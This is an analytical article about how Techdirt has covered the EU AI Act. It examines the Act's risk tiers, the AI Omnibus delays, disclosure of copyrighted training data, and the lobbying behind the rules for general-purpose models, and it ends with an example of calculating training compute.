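# Techdirt on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

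## What is the EU AI Act, and what has Techdirt published about it?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until August 2028. Techdirt is an American technology policy blog that Mike Masnick founded and still edits. Its writers have argued that the Act will hold back AI in Europe, much as they had argued about earlier European internet rules. But they have written very little about the Act itself. Two articles make up most of that coverage, and Masnick wrote neither.

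Glyn Moody wrote the earlier Techdirt article, *EU Parliament Fails To Understand That The Right To Read Is The Right To Train* (2023), which first appeared on Walled Culture, a blog about copyright. It criticises a single amendment that would have required AI developers to summarise the copyrighted material they train on.

The later article, *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash*, is a review of the year by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called "AI Panic". She usually writes about people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity, whom she calls "doomers", and the journalists and film-makers who, in her view, indulge them. For example, Weiss-Blatt (2026), *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, attacked a documentary for letting doomers speak unchallenged. Her review of 2024 presents the AI Act as one of two "cautionary tales" about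 what happens when lawmakers listen to doomers. The other is SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed.

### How the Act works

The Act is an unfamiliar kind of law for American readers. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) traces its structure to Europe's product-safety rules. Under those rules, a manufacturer has to show that a product is safe before selling it, instead of waiting for someone to sue. The Act applies this approach to AI, and what a provider has to show depends on how risky the use is.

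The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers uses that the Act bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring and systems that detect employees' emotions at work (with an exception for medical and safety reasons).

The tier below the bans covers high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it serves a listed purpose in one of eight sensitive areas, including law enforcement and border control, or if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must set up a risk management system, keep logs, check data quality, arrange human oversight, register the system in an EU database and write instructions for its users. A provider who later changes the system substantially may have to go through the assessment again.

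The third level carries only transparency duties. A chatbot has to tell people that they are not talking to a human, and deepfakes need a label. Everything else falls into the fourth level, where the Act imposes no duties. While preparing its proposal, the Commission estimated that about 85% of AI systems would fall there. That estimate is older than ChatGPT, so it is a rough guide at best, but it means the Act was never a general licensing scheme for AI.

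Large language models fit this scheme badly because the levels depend on what a system is for, and these models can serve almost any purpose. The Act therefore has a separate tier for general-purpose models. It treats a model as a component that becomes a system once somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. The duties in this tier fall on the company that provides the model, whatever others later build with it, and include publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, identified by the amount of computation used in training, have further duties because such models may pose a "systemic risk". The Commission can adjust the computation threshold and the list of high-risk uses without proposing a new law.

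### From the proposal to the AI Omnibus

EU laws usually start with a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position and then negotiate a common text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, with 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU ban for AI social-scoring and biometric profiling* (2023).

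The vote was on Parliament's position as a whole, which was in some respects stricter than the eventual law. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reported that members wanted a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing. They also wanted to stop companies from scraping faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases. Negotiators kept the scraping ban but dropped the full ban on biometric surveillance. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* reports that the December 2023 deal lets police identify people remotely in public places if a court approves and the crime is on a strict list. They may do so live only at limited times and places, and for purposes such as searching for victims of abduction or trafficking.

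The timetable then slipped. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments now known as the AI Omnibus. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for Parliament, explains that member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, and that the technical standards for complying with the high-risk duties were late too. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas had been due to start six days later, on 2 August, but were postponed by sixteen months.

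The Omnibus also loosened some rules and tightened others. Somewhat larger companies now get some of the relief that the Act had reserved for start-ups and small firms, such as simpler technical documentation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, gained power over more of the systems that companies build on those models. The Omnibus also newly bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

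The table's dates from August 2024 onwards come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which accounts for the Omnibus, and from the Commission's FAQ. The right-hand column shows when the two Techdirt articles appeared.

| Date | The AI Act | Techdirt |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | |
| 26 October 2023 | | Moody's article |
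| December 2023 | Deal on the final text | |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | |
| 30 December 2024 | | Weiss-Blatt's article |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply | |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties apply; enforcement starts | |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material apply | |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties reach general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | |
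| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas apply | |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | |

### How much Techdirt has written about the Act

Both articles came out before any duty under the Act applied, so neither could observe what companies did once they had to comply. Moody wrote about a draft, four months after Parliament's vote and some weeks before the deal, and made the prediction conditional on the amendment surviving. Weiss-Blatt had the final text but wrote a month before the first bans took effect, and her evidence is mostly what other people said about the Act in 2024.

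Neither writer discusses the banned uses or the specific duties for high-risk systems, which are central to the Act's risk-based scheme. Both single out rules that ended up in the tier for general-purpose models. Moody focuses on the summary of training material, and Weiss-Blatt on the decision to include such models in the Act at all. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, so the delay doesn't show that the EU conceded the critics' point. The duties for general-purpose models still took effect in August 2025, as planned, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

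Techdirt files its articles under tags, and a copy of its "ai act" page from 28 May 2026 lists only one article, by Moody. The true number may be higher. A stored copy of the tag page for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also lists only one article, although Techdirt has published several on that law. The "ai act" page also omits Weiss-Blatt's piece, which gives the Act only a few paragraphs.

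Masnick follows both AI policy and European enforcement. They come up together on *Ctrl-Alt-Speech*, a weekly podcast about online speech that he hosts with Ben Whitelaw. One 2026 episode covered plans for an American AI regulator and an €890 million EU fine on Google, but had no item on the AI Act. For Masnick's views on European regulation, readers have to turn to Techdirt's coverage of two older laws.

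### The GDPR

The first of these is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. A year later, in Techdirt's *One Year Into The GDPR*, Masnick called it a "total failure." He mainly argued that the law had strengthened the companies its defenders hoped to rein in. Google and Facebook could afford to comply, but smaller firms struggled with the cost, and some investors concluded that these firms could no longer compete. Masnick drew on examples collected by Alec Stapp, including one study's estimate that venture capital investment in EU startups had fallen by as much as 50 percent. He also criticized the law for giving users a stream of pop-up notices that nobody reads.

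Masnick did not think tougher enforcement would help, because it would entrench the big companies further. He proposed a technical solution instead, moving from platforms to open protocols so that services no longer hold users' data and users decide which apps may see it.

Techdirt's *Another Report Shows The GDPR Benefited Google And Facebook* (June 2019) repeated the argument about cost. It conceded that compliance was expensive for the giants too, but argued that the law reduced competition because smaller competitors were less able to afford it. Weiss-Blatt's article on the AI Act raises a similar worry about young companies.

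Some of Masnick's readers disagreed in the comments, and a couple of their points are good. One quoted the GDPR, under which silence or a pre-ticked box does not count as consent and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If so, many of the pop-ups that Masnick blamed on the law were breaches of it, and the obvious remedy would be enforcement, which Masnick had ruled out. Another reader saw a sign that the law was working in the article's survey finding that 55% of respondents had worked on mergers that collapsed over a target company's data protection. The drop in startup investment is harder to explain away, though a single year is a short time in which to judge such a large law.

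Techdirt's one direct discussion of how a European law applies to a chatbot also concerns the GDPR. On 29 April 2024 noyb, the privacy group founded by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT makes up facts about real people, as Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reported. The GDPR requires that personal information be accurate and that people can find out what a company holds on them and where it came from. According to noyb, OpenAI admitted that it could not correct ChatGPT's statements or identify their source. Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn't Store Your Data?* expressed respect for noyb and its record but criticized this complaint as going too far. As the title suggests, the doubt is whether rights of access and correction, which clearly suit a database with an entry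 under someone's name, make as much sense for a program that composes a new answer each time.

### The Digital Services Act

Techdirt's writing on the Digital Services Act (DSA) is more divided, and it includes some real support for the European side. The DSA dates from 2022 and requires large platforms to deal with illegal content and to manage wider risks. Its drafters insisted that officials could not use it for censorship. In October 2023, after the Hamas attacks on Israel, the commissioner in charge of enforcing it, Thierry Breton, sent public letters to the big platforms demanding swift action on illegal content and disinformation. (Breton was also the commissioner who announced the AI Act deal that December.)

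Techdirt's *DSA Framers Insisted It Was Carefully Calibrated Against Censorship* (2023) treats Breton's letters as proof that the drafters' assurances were worth little. Disinformation is often legal, and the DSA does not order platforms to remove it. The article relies on a point-by-point objection to the letters from the human rights group Access Now. For instance, the DSA sets no 24-hour deadline for replying to the Commission, and it does not oblige a platform to enforce all of its own policies "consistently and diligently". This is a strong criticism, but mainly of Breton, because it shows that his letters went beyond the law's more careful text.

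On 18 December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. Masnick, a frequent critic of X's owner, Elon Musk, took Musk's side in Techdirt's *The EU's Investigation Of ExTwitter Is Ridiculous & Censorial*. The Commission wanted to examine whether Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts, was effective against manipulation. Masnick asked how anyone would measure that, and why it was the EU's business. The Commission also suspected that X's blue checkmarks, once a sign of a verified identity and now sold to subscribers, deceived users. Masnick thought selling them was foolish, but that a government shouldn't correct the decision. In the same article, he still called the DSA "more thoughtful and careful in its approach than most US legislation" on social media.

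The case ended on 5 December 2025 with a €120 million fine for three transparency failures, the first of which was the misleading checkmark, as Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The other two were a broken archive of advertisements and a refusal to share data with researchers. American politicians called the fine censorship, and the Trump administration barred several Europeans from entering the United States. Tech Policy Press' *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why It Matters* notes that Masnick wrote against the bans. Masnick then defended the fine in Techdirt's *The Trump Admin's Own Investigators Found No EU Internet Censorship*, responding to a Washington Post report that State Department staff had looked for evidence of European censorship under the DSA and found none. Masnick pointed out that no charge against X concerned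 what its users may post. Masnick also credited the EU with pushing Breton out after he overstepped, and argued that this would not happen to an American official who did the same.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 article. The case itself explains part of the difference, because the original investigation covered Community Notes and "information manipulation", which are much closer to speech than anything the fine covered. But Masnick seems to have changed his position on the checkmarks. He called that complaint "ridiculous" in 2023 and later treated it as an ordinary matter of not misleading users.

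## Why did Techdirt object to the rule on disclosing training data?

The European Parliament, not the Commission, wanted generative AI companies to summarise their copyrighted training material. Glyn Moody attacked this requirement on Techdirt in October 2023. He thought that nobody could comply with it, that existing copyright law made it unnecessary, and that copyright owners should not control AI training. The final law largely removed the compliance problem but did not settle the other two disputes.

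### Moody's argument

Moody's first objection is the volume of material. Generative models learn from enormous amounts of text and images, much of it from the web, so summarising the copyrighted part could mean, in a line Moody quotes, "providing a summary of half the internet". Developers would also struggle to know what to include, because copyright arises without registration and, as Moody points out, it is often unclear whether a particular item is under copyright.

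Moody also argues that copyright owners do not need the summary because they can already keep their work out. EU law lets developers copy and analyse material from the web unless the owner objects. This point and the line about half the internet both come from *AI Act Under Threat from Pointless Copyright Demands*, published on the Disruptive Competition Project (DisCo) blog. The blog is run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta. Some of those members would have had to write the summaries, but Moody's article does not mention the connection. DisCo's short account of the copyright rules is accurate enough, but its verdict that the new duty was "burdensome and impractical" came from the industry that would have had to comply.

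Moody's final argument extends a principle from an earlier column, "the right to read is the right to mine", meaning that anyone entitled to read a text should also be free to analyse it by computer. For AI, this becomes "the right to read is the right to train". On this view, a publisher who sells access to a text and then charges again for training is being paid twice for the same thing. Moody predicted that the EU would become a "backwater" for AI if the requirement survived.

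The principle that the right to read is the right to train fits badly with the appeal to existing law. DisCo defended the owner's right to object as a fair balance, but the principle would abolish that right, so Moody is relying on a safeguard that conflicts with it. Moody doesn't seem to like the safeguard much either. Techdirt's *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (2026), also by Moody, describes the EU Copyright Directive as the culmination of a growing incompatibility between traditional copyright law and the online world.

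### The text and data mining exception

DisCo had in mind Article 4 of that Directive, which dates from 2019. Text and data mining means any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to produce information, such as patterns or trends. Article 4 lets anyone, including a for-profit company, copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to the work and the owner has not reserved the right to mine it. Article 3 has a separate exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and owners cannot opt out of it. Quintais (2025), in *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act*, considers it mostly settled that "mining" covers training AI models, although some scholars still disagree.

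So EU law already accepts a weaker version of Moody's slogan, in which the right to read is the right to train unless the owner objects.

The Disruptive Competition Project lists Radio France among several French media companies that blocked OpenAI from using their content for training. A website can do this with a few lines in robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers, or automated visitors, should leave alone. A crawler that follows the file skips those pages, and the broadcaster can then try to sell OpenAI a licence.

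This suits Radio France, which controls its own website and can guess that AI companies want what is on it. It is much less useful to someone whose work is on other people's sites. A reader of Moody's article asked in the comments how a French author could opt out after discovering that a model was trained on Books3, a collection of books that included a pirated copy of the author's own. A robots.txt file on the author's website would not have affected that copy. Article 4 probably doesn't cover pirated copies anyway, since it requires the developer to have lawful access, but authors have to find out about a copy before they can act.

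João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, had made the same point five months before Moody wrote. In Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, he wrote that the opt-out has a clear shortcoming, because owners need some way to know whether developers have used, or will use, their work. Communia, a group that campaigns for the public domain, supported the opt-out approach but wanted developers to disclose their training data for this reason. Some supporters of the exception therefore thought it needed disclosure to work. This is a serious problem for Moody, who treats the exception as a reason to do without disclosure.

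It is also unclear what counts as a valid opt-out. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled on a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets for training image generators. LAION won because the court treated it as a research organisation, so no opt-out could apply. But the court added in passing that an opt-out written in ordinary language in a website's terms of service could be valid. Quintais thinks this is wrong, because the Directive's preamble calls for a machine-readable opt-out. Quintais also notes that the AI Act's copyright duties apply to model providers, so they do not cover an organisation like LAION when it only compiles a dataset.

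### From Parliament's amendment to the template

Parliament's text called for a sufficiently detailed summary of the use of "training data protected under copyright law". Quintais, writing about a leaked draft of the duty in a Wolters Kluwer article, was nearly as harsh as Moody. He argued that the duty was "impossible to comply with" if the aim was an itemised list of copyrighted works. Almost any piece of writing is original enough to attract copyright, ownership can differ from country to country, and records of who owns what are poor. But Quintais wanted lawmakers to fix the duty, for example by asking developers to make their best efforts to document how they handle copyrighted data.

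Moody read the amendment in its most demanding form. The phrase "all copyrighted material" is DisCo's, and Moody compared the amendment to a French proposal to list every author whose work a system had used. Parliament had asked for a summary, which is much less than a full list. Still, developers would have had to work out what copyright protected, and the text did not specify how much detail was sufficient.

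Article 53(1)(d) of the final law requires "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" that follows an official template. The duty itself no longer mentions copyright, so it is broader, covering everything in the training data. It is also much easier to meet, because providers no longer have to sort protected works from unprotected ones. The need to sort them was the stronger of Moody's two practical objections. The law's preamble addresses the other, volume, by calling for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed".

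The European Commission published the template on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. How much a provider must disclose depends on where the data came from.

| Source of data | What the provider must disclose | What it may leave general or omit |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, meaning over 3% of the public data of that type (text, images and so on) | Smaller datasets |
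| Data licensed from copyright owners | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of content | Names of the owners and works |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known | All others |
| Web pages it scraped | Its crawlers and how they behave, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Other domains, and all individual works |
| Its users' data | Whether it used any, and from which services | Any further detail |
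| AI-generated data | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market | Most details of unreleased models |

Small and medium-sized firms need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer. All providers must also explain how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. But they do not have to reveal the exact mix of their data, and they give its total size only in broad bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process).

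The list of domains, which could be very long, is the requirement closest to Moody's "half the internet". A company that scraped five million domains would have to name 500,000 of them. But its own crawler has already visited those addresses, nobody has to check who owns the pages, and the Commission accepts a downloadable file. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 may also leave gaps, with an explanation, if the information is missing or would take disproportionate effort to recover.

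So the burden that Moody feared did not become law. Naming a dataset may still help a competitor or invite a lawsuit, which is presumably why companies care about the details. But Moody's principle gives little reason to oppose disclosure in this form, because someone can believe that training needs no permission and still want to know what went into a model. The European Commission gives several reasons for the summary besides copyright. For example, it may help people exercise their privacy rights, or help companies building on a model judge how diverse its data is.

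Moody's practical objections apply better to a California bill, A.B. 412, which, unlike the EU rule, would make developers identify the copyrighted works they train on. In June 2026 Joe Mullin argued on Techdirt that this was practically impossible, partly because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works.

### Too weak or too strict?

Copyright owners have the opposite complaint about the final rule. When the template came out, a coalition of authors', publishers' and producers' organisations objected that it did not give them meaningful protection. A novelist can read a complete, accurate summary and still not know whether a model was trained on a particular book. The owner of a small website outside the top 10% can ask the provider whether it used the site, but the Commission only recommends that providers answer. The AI Office can fine a provider that breaks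 the rule up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it will not check individual works, and the fine does not go to authors. Quintais explains that breaking the rule is not in itself copyright infringement.

PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe (a human rights body separate from the EU), complains that AI companies scrape creators' work without permission or payment, under laws that are neither clear nor fit for purpose. Botero writes in *The EU AI copyright playbook* that a report from the EU's own Parliament recommends that developers be responsible for documenting where their datasets come from, and that owners be paid.

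The report is not binding, but it alarmed the trade group behind DisCo. In March 2026 CCIA Europe (2026) urged the EU to "Let the Copyright Directive and AI Act do their job." In 2023 its blog had said the AI Act needed no copyright rules. This is weak evidence that companies are happy with the summary, because a lobby group will defend an existing rule against a stricter one. But it would be strange to defend a rule they still thought was impossible to follow.

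Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, still finds the copyright duties too strict. It objects mainly to the opt-out, which the AI Act reinforces by requiring providers to adopt a policy for respecting it. The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice sets out one way to do so. Companies that sign it commit to train only on material they can lawfully access, to obey machine-readable opt-outs, and to prevent their models from reproducing protected works. They must also ensure that opting out of AI training does not make a website harder to find in their search engines.

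Bruegel's *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright problem* (2025), written about a draft of the Code, estimated that opt-outs already covered 25–30% of online content. It argued that developers can negotiate licences with a few big publishers but not with millions of small ones, and that start-ups cannot afford the fees. If that is right, the DisCo argument that Moody borrowed has a drawback he did not mention, because copyright owners' existing right to opt out may restrict AI developers far more than a summary of training data does.

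Six months later, Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) acknowledged that the template had softened the disclosure duty by limiting it to the most relevant domains. It credited this change with enabling most major developers to sign the Code, though Meta did not sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter. But it still called for a wider copyright exception, modelled on patents. Anyone may study a patented invention and build on it, but only the patent holder may sell copies. A similar rule for copyright would give developers roughly the right to train that Moody wants, and owners could object only to what models produce.

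Bruegel's case depends on its claim that training alone does owners no economic harm. That seems plausible for a single blog post among billions of pages. I'm less confident about news, where a chatbot's answer can replace a visit to the publisher's site, though Bruegel would say this is a problem with outputs.

### Enforcement and the first court case

Providers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty took effect. They found four, along with a similar document from Microsoft not labelled as a summary. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The four came from much smaller providers: Hugging Face, Bria AI, a Swiss public initiative and a Polish open project.

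Blankvoort and colleagues scored each document on up to 242 points, such as whether it named a contact and described its sources clearly. The four summaries scored between 82% and 93% for transparency, with the Swiss one highest. Microsoft's document scored 33%. Small teams can evidently fill in the form, but these were mostly open projects with little to hide, and Bria trains only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how much of a burden the form would be for a company that guards its data closely.

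The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers three weeks after its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic as well, but about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

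The EU's Court of Justice has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a press publisher, sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. The Court has not ruled yet, but one of its advisers has published *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), which mostly favors developers on training. Szpunar accepts that training involves copying protected works, but he finds that this does not conflict with their normal exploitation or cause unreasonable harm to their owners. He therefore sees no reason in the general limits on copyright exceptions to read the text and data mining exception more narrowly.

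Szpunar, however, regards the training questions as hypothetical because nothing in the case supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Disclosure is supposed to make it easier for publishers to show that a model was trained on their work, but a summary might not help a publisher outside the top 10% of domains.

The part of the case that Szpunar considers relevant concerns articles the chatbot retrieves from the web while answering a question. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach copyright rules* (2026) reported that this use may breach publishers' rights. The training-data summary would not help a publisher detect it, because the template's mandatory sections exclude material that a model only looks up while running.

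## Why did a Techdirt writer blame the rules for general-purpose models on panic?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks doomers frightened the EU into regulating general-purpose models. Her main evidence is that Max Tegmark, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, successfully lobbied for the rules. But Tegmark started lobbying before the panic she describes, and many people with more ordinary worries wanted the same thing. Fear probably mattered more in 2023, when lawmakers added stricter duties for the most powerful models. Even those duties are much milder than the bans and licences Weiss-Blatt attacks in the same article.

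### Weiss-Blatt's argument

Weiss-Blatt's review of 2024 describes a pattern in which doomers scare people and use the fear to win support for strict rules, and the lawmakers who listened to them later regret it. She blames the regret on an extreme ideology and on vague bills that ignore trade-offs.

Much of Weiss-Blatt's argument is about money. She says $1.6 billion from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with its resources, has built up hundreds of organisations concerned with human extinction. She calls this a top-down movement that depends on a few billionaires. But the total includes a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million to one group, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), so it is a poor guide to what anyone spent on lobbying, let alone in Brussels.

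Weiss-Blatt also links FLI to the AI Act. She quotes Tegmark, FLI's president, as saying, "There won't be any humans on the planet in the not-too-distant future." "Next thing you know," she continues, Tegmark was addressing the US Congress and "successfully pushing the EU" to include general-purpose systems in the Act. She promises to return to this, but her later passage on the Act covers complaints about the law's effects, including the regrets of Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting, and Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. It doesn't mention Tegmark. The article itself therefore offers very little support for the claim that panic produced the rules.

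### Did Tegmark get general-purpose models into the Act?

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 left out general-purpose models. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites minutes showing that the Commission saw no need even to define them, "as only high-risk use is regulated." FLI and others objected in a public consultation that August.

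The Council's first draft to mention general-purpose systems, in November 2021, exempted them. Selling such a system would not by itself bring a company under the Act, and whoever put it to a regulated use would take on the provider's duties. *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the draft article. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026), FLI's head of European policy, calls this draft the earliest hint that the models needed their own treatment, which is a generous description of an exemption.

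The movement that Weiss-Blatt blames meets on the forum, but forum members disagreed about the draft. One commenter leaned towards the exemption because no regulation seemed better than inappropriate regulation.

Speaking to the European Parliament by video link on 21 March 2022, Tegmark asked for general-purpose systems to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*. Two months later France, which then chaired the Council, proposed those requirements along with a risk management system. Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, reported this under the headline "France backs major FLI position". FLI had run a workshop for parliamentary assistants shortly before.

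So Weiss-Blatt is right that Tegmark pushed for the change and that the EU moved towards his position. It is much harder to show that he caused it. A lobby group has an incentive to claim credit for a success, and several other speakers at the March hearing took the same side. Catelijne Muller, who heads the Dutch group ALLAI, compared general-purpose AI to chemicals, whose makers have responsibilities even when they don't know how buyers will use them. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) records that ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, argued for duties on providers in a letter that FLI published in October 2022.

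Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, later helped lead a brief with the same demand. The AI Now Institute published it with more than 50 signatories. In her 2026 review of an AI documentary, Weiss-Blatt herself lists Gebru among the voices on AI ethics, not among the doomers.

FLI's own case at this stage had little to do with extinction. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) pointed to a language model's bias against Muslims and to a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. It also argued that leaving general-purpose models out of the Act would hurt small European companies. A start-up that built a hiring tool on an American model would have to prove that the tool met the high-risk rules, although only the American company could see how the model worked. This is a sensible argument about who should bear the cost of compliance, and someone who dismisses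 the risk of extinction could accept it.

Weiss-Blatt's claim is about what persuaded lawmakers, and these are the arguments that FLI gave them. That holds even if FLI chose them because they would be more persuasive in Brussels and its real motive was fear of extinction, which may well be true of Tegmark. Her chronology is also wrong. She presents Tegmark's success in Europe as a result of the panic that followed ChatGPT, but the hearing took place eight months before ChatGPT came out.

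Opponents of these rules also had plenty of money. Schyns reports that Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk", and that Microsoft saw no need for a section on them. In September 2022 the US government warned that the proposed duties would in some cases be impossible to meet. By mid-January 2023, members of Parliament had recorded 28 meetings on AI with Google and 14 with Microsoft, while FLI was not among the ten most frequent visitors. These figures are incomplete because most members didn't have to report their meetings.

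In December 2022, the Council took a position that gave both sides something. It agreed that providers should have some duties but left the Commission to decide which ones, at least a year and a half later.

### How ChatGPT changed the negotiations

Mazzini provides better evidence for Weiss-Blatt's view than Tegmark does. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* summarises an interview in which he said that ChatGPT appeared a week before the Council finished its draft, and that this created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios". In March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. That September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke of the risk of extinction in her annual address. The article concludes that lawmakers "bolted" a new section onto a nearly finished law because they wanted to pass something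 before the 2024 elections.

Mazzini saw the law being made, so his account deserves weight, although he now regrets the law and might be inclined to blame the rush. Uuk agrees that ChatGPT made the gap in the proposal "politically impossible to ignore", but the two disagree about whether lawmakers panicked or adapted sensibly to a new technology. The earlier drafts support Uuk's view on whether to regulate these models at all, because the Council had been discussing that for a year. Mazzini has a stronger case on how to regulate them.

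Parliament's position of June 2023 required providers of "foundation models", its term for adaptable models such as the one behind ChatGPT, to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. By October, negotiators were discussing a higher tier for models whose abilities "may not yet be fully understood", with regular checks by outside auditors. This proposal was closer to what doomers were asking for.

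France, which had proposed duties in 2022, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) connects France's reversal to Mistral, a French start-up that had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, said the rules would effectively ban European language models. Germany had a similar company, Aleph Alpha.

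Corporate Europe Observatory also counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies or trade associations and 12 were with civil society. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it was looking for this result, but the imbalance is large. The group even argues that talk of extinction helped the big companies by getting them meetings with political leaders and distracting attention from the harm AI was already doing.

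The provisional deal of 9 December 2023 kept the higher tier but had no general requirement for outside audits. Fear may explain why the tier exists, but not why the rules became weaker in the last months of 2023, the year Weiss-Blatt calls "The Year of AI Panic".

By contrast, Ruschemeier (2026), in *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, blames exaggerated promises about innovation and an "AI race" for the EU's recent attempts to loosen its digital rules.

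### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

The table sets out the main duties, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists in a chart. Open-source models lose their exemption if they pose systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary models | Open-source models without systemic risk | All models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
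| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

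To qualify as open-source, a model needs a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The provider must also publish its weights (the numbers that training produces) and information about its design and use. The European Commission's *Recital 104*, part of the Act's preamble, cites this openness as a reason to relax the documentation duties. The copyright duties remain because published weights don't show what data the provider trained the model on.

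Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, such as help with a major cyberattack or a biological weapon. These models are hard to identify early because people may discover what a model can do only after its release. The Act therefore uses training computation as a proxy, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations.

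A common rule of thumb estimates a model's training computation as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Two examples fall on either side of the line:

- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.
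- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold.

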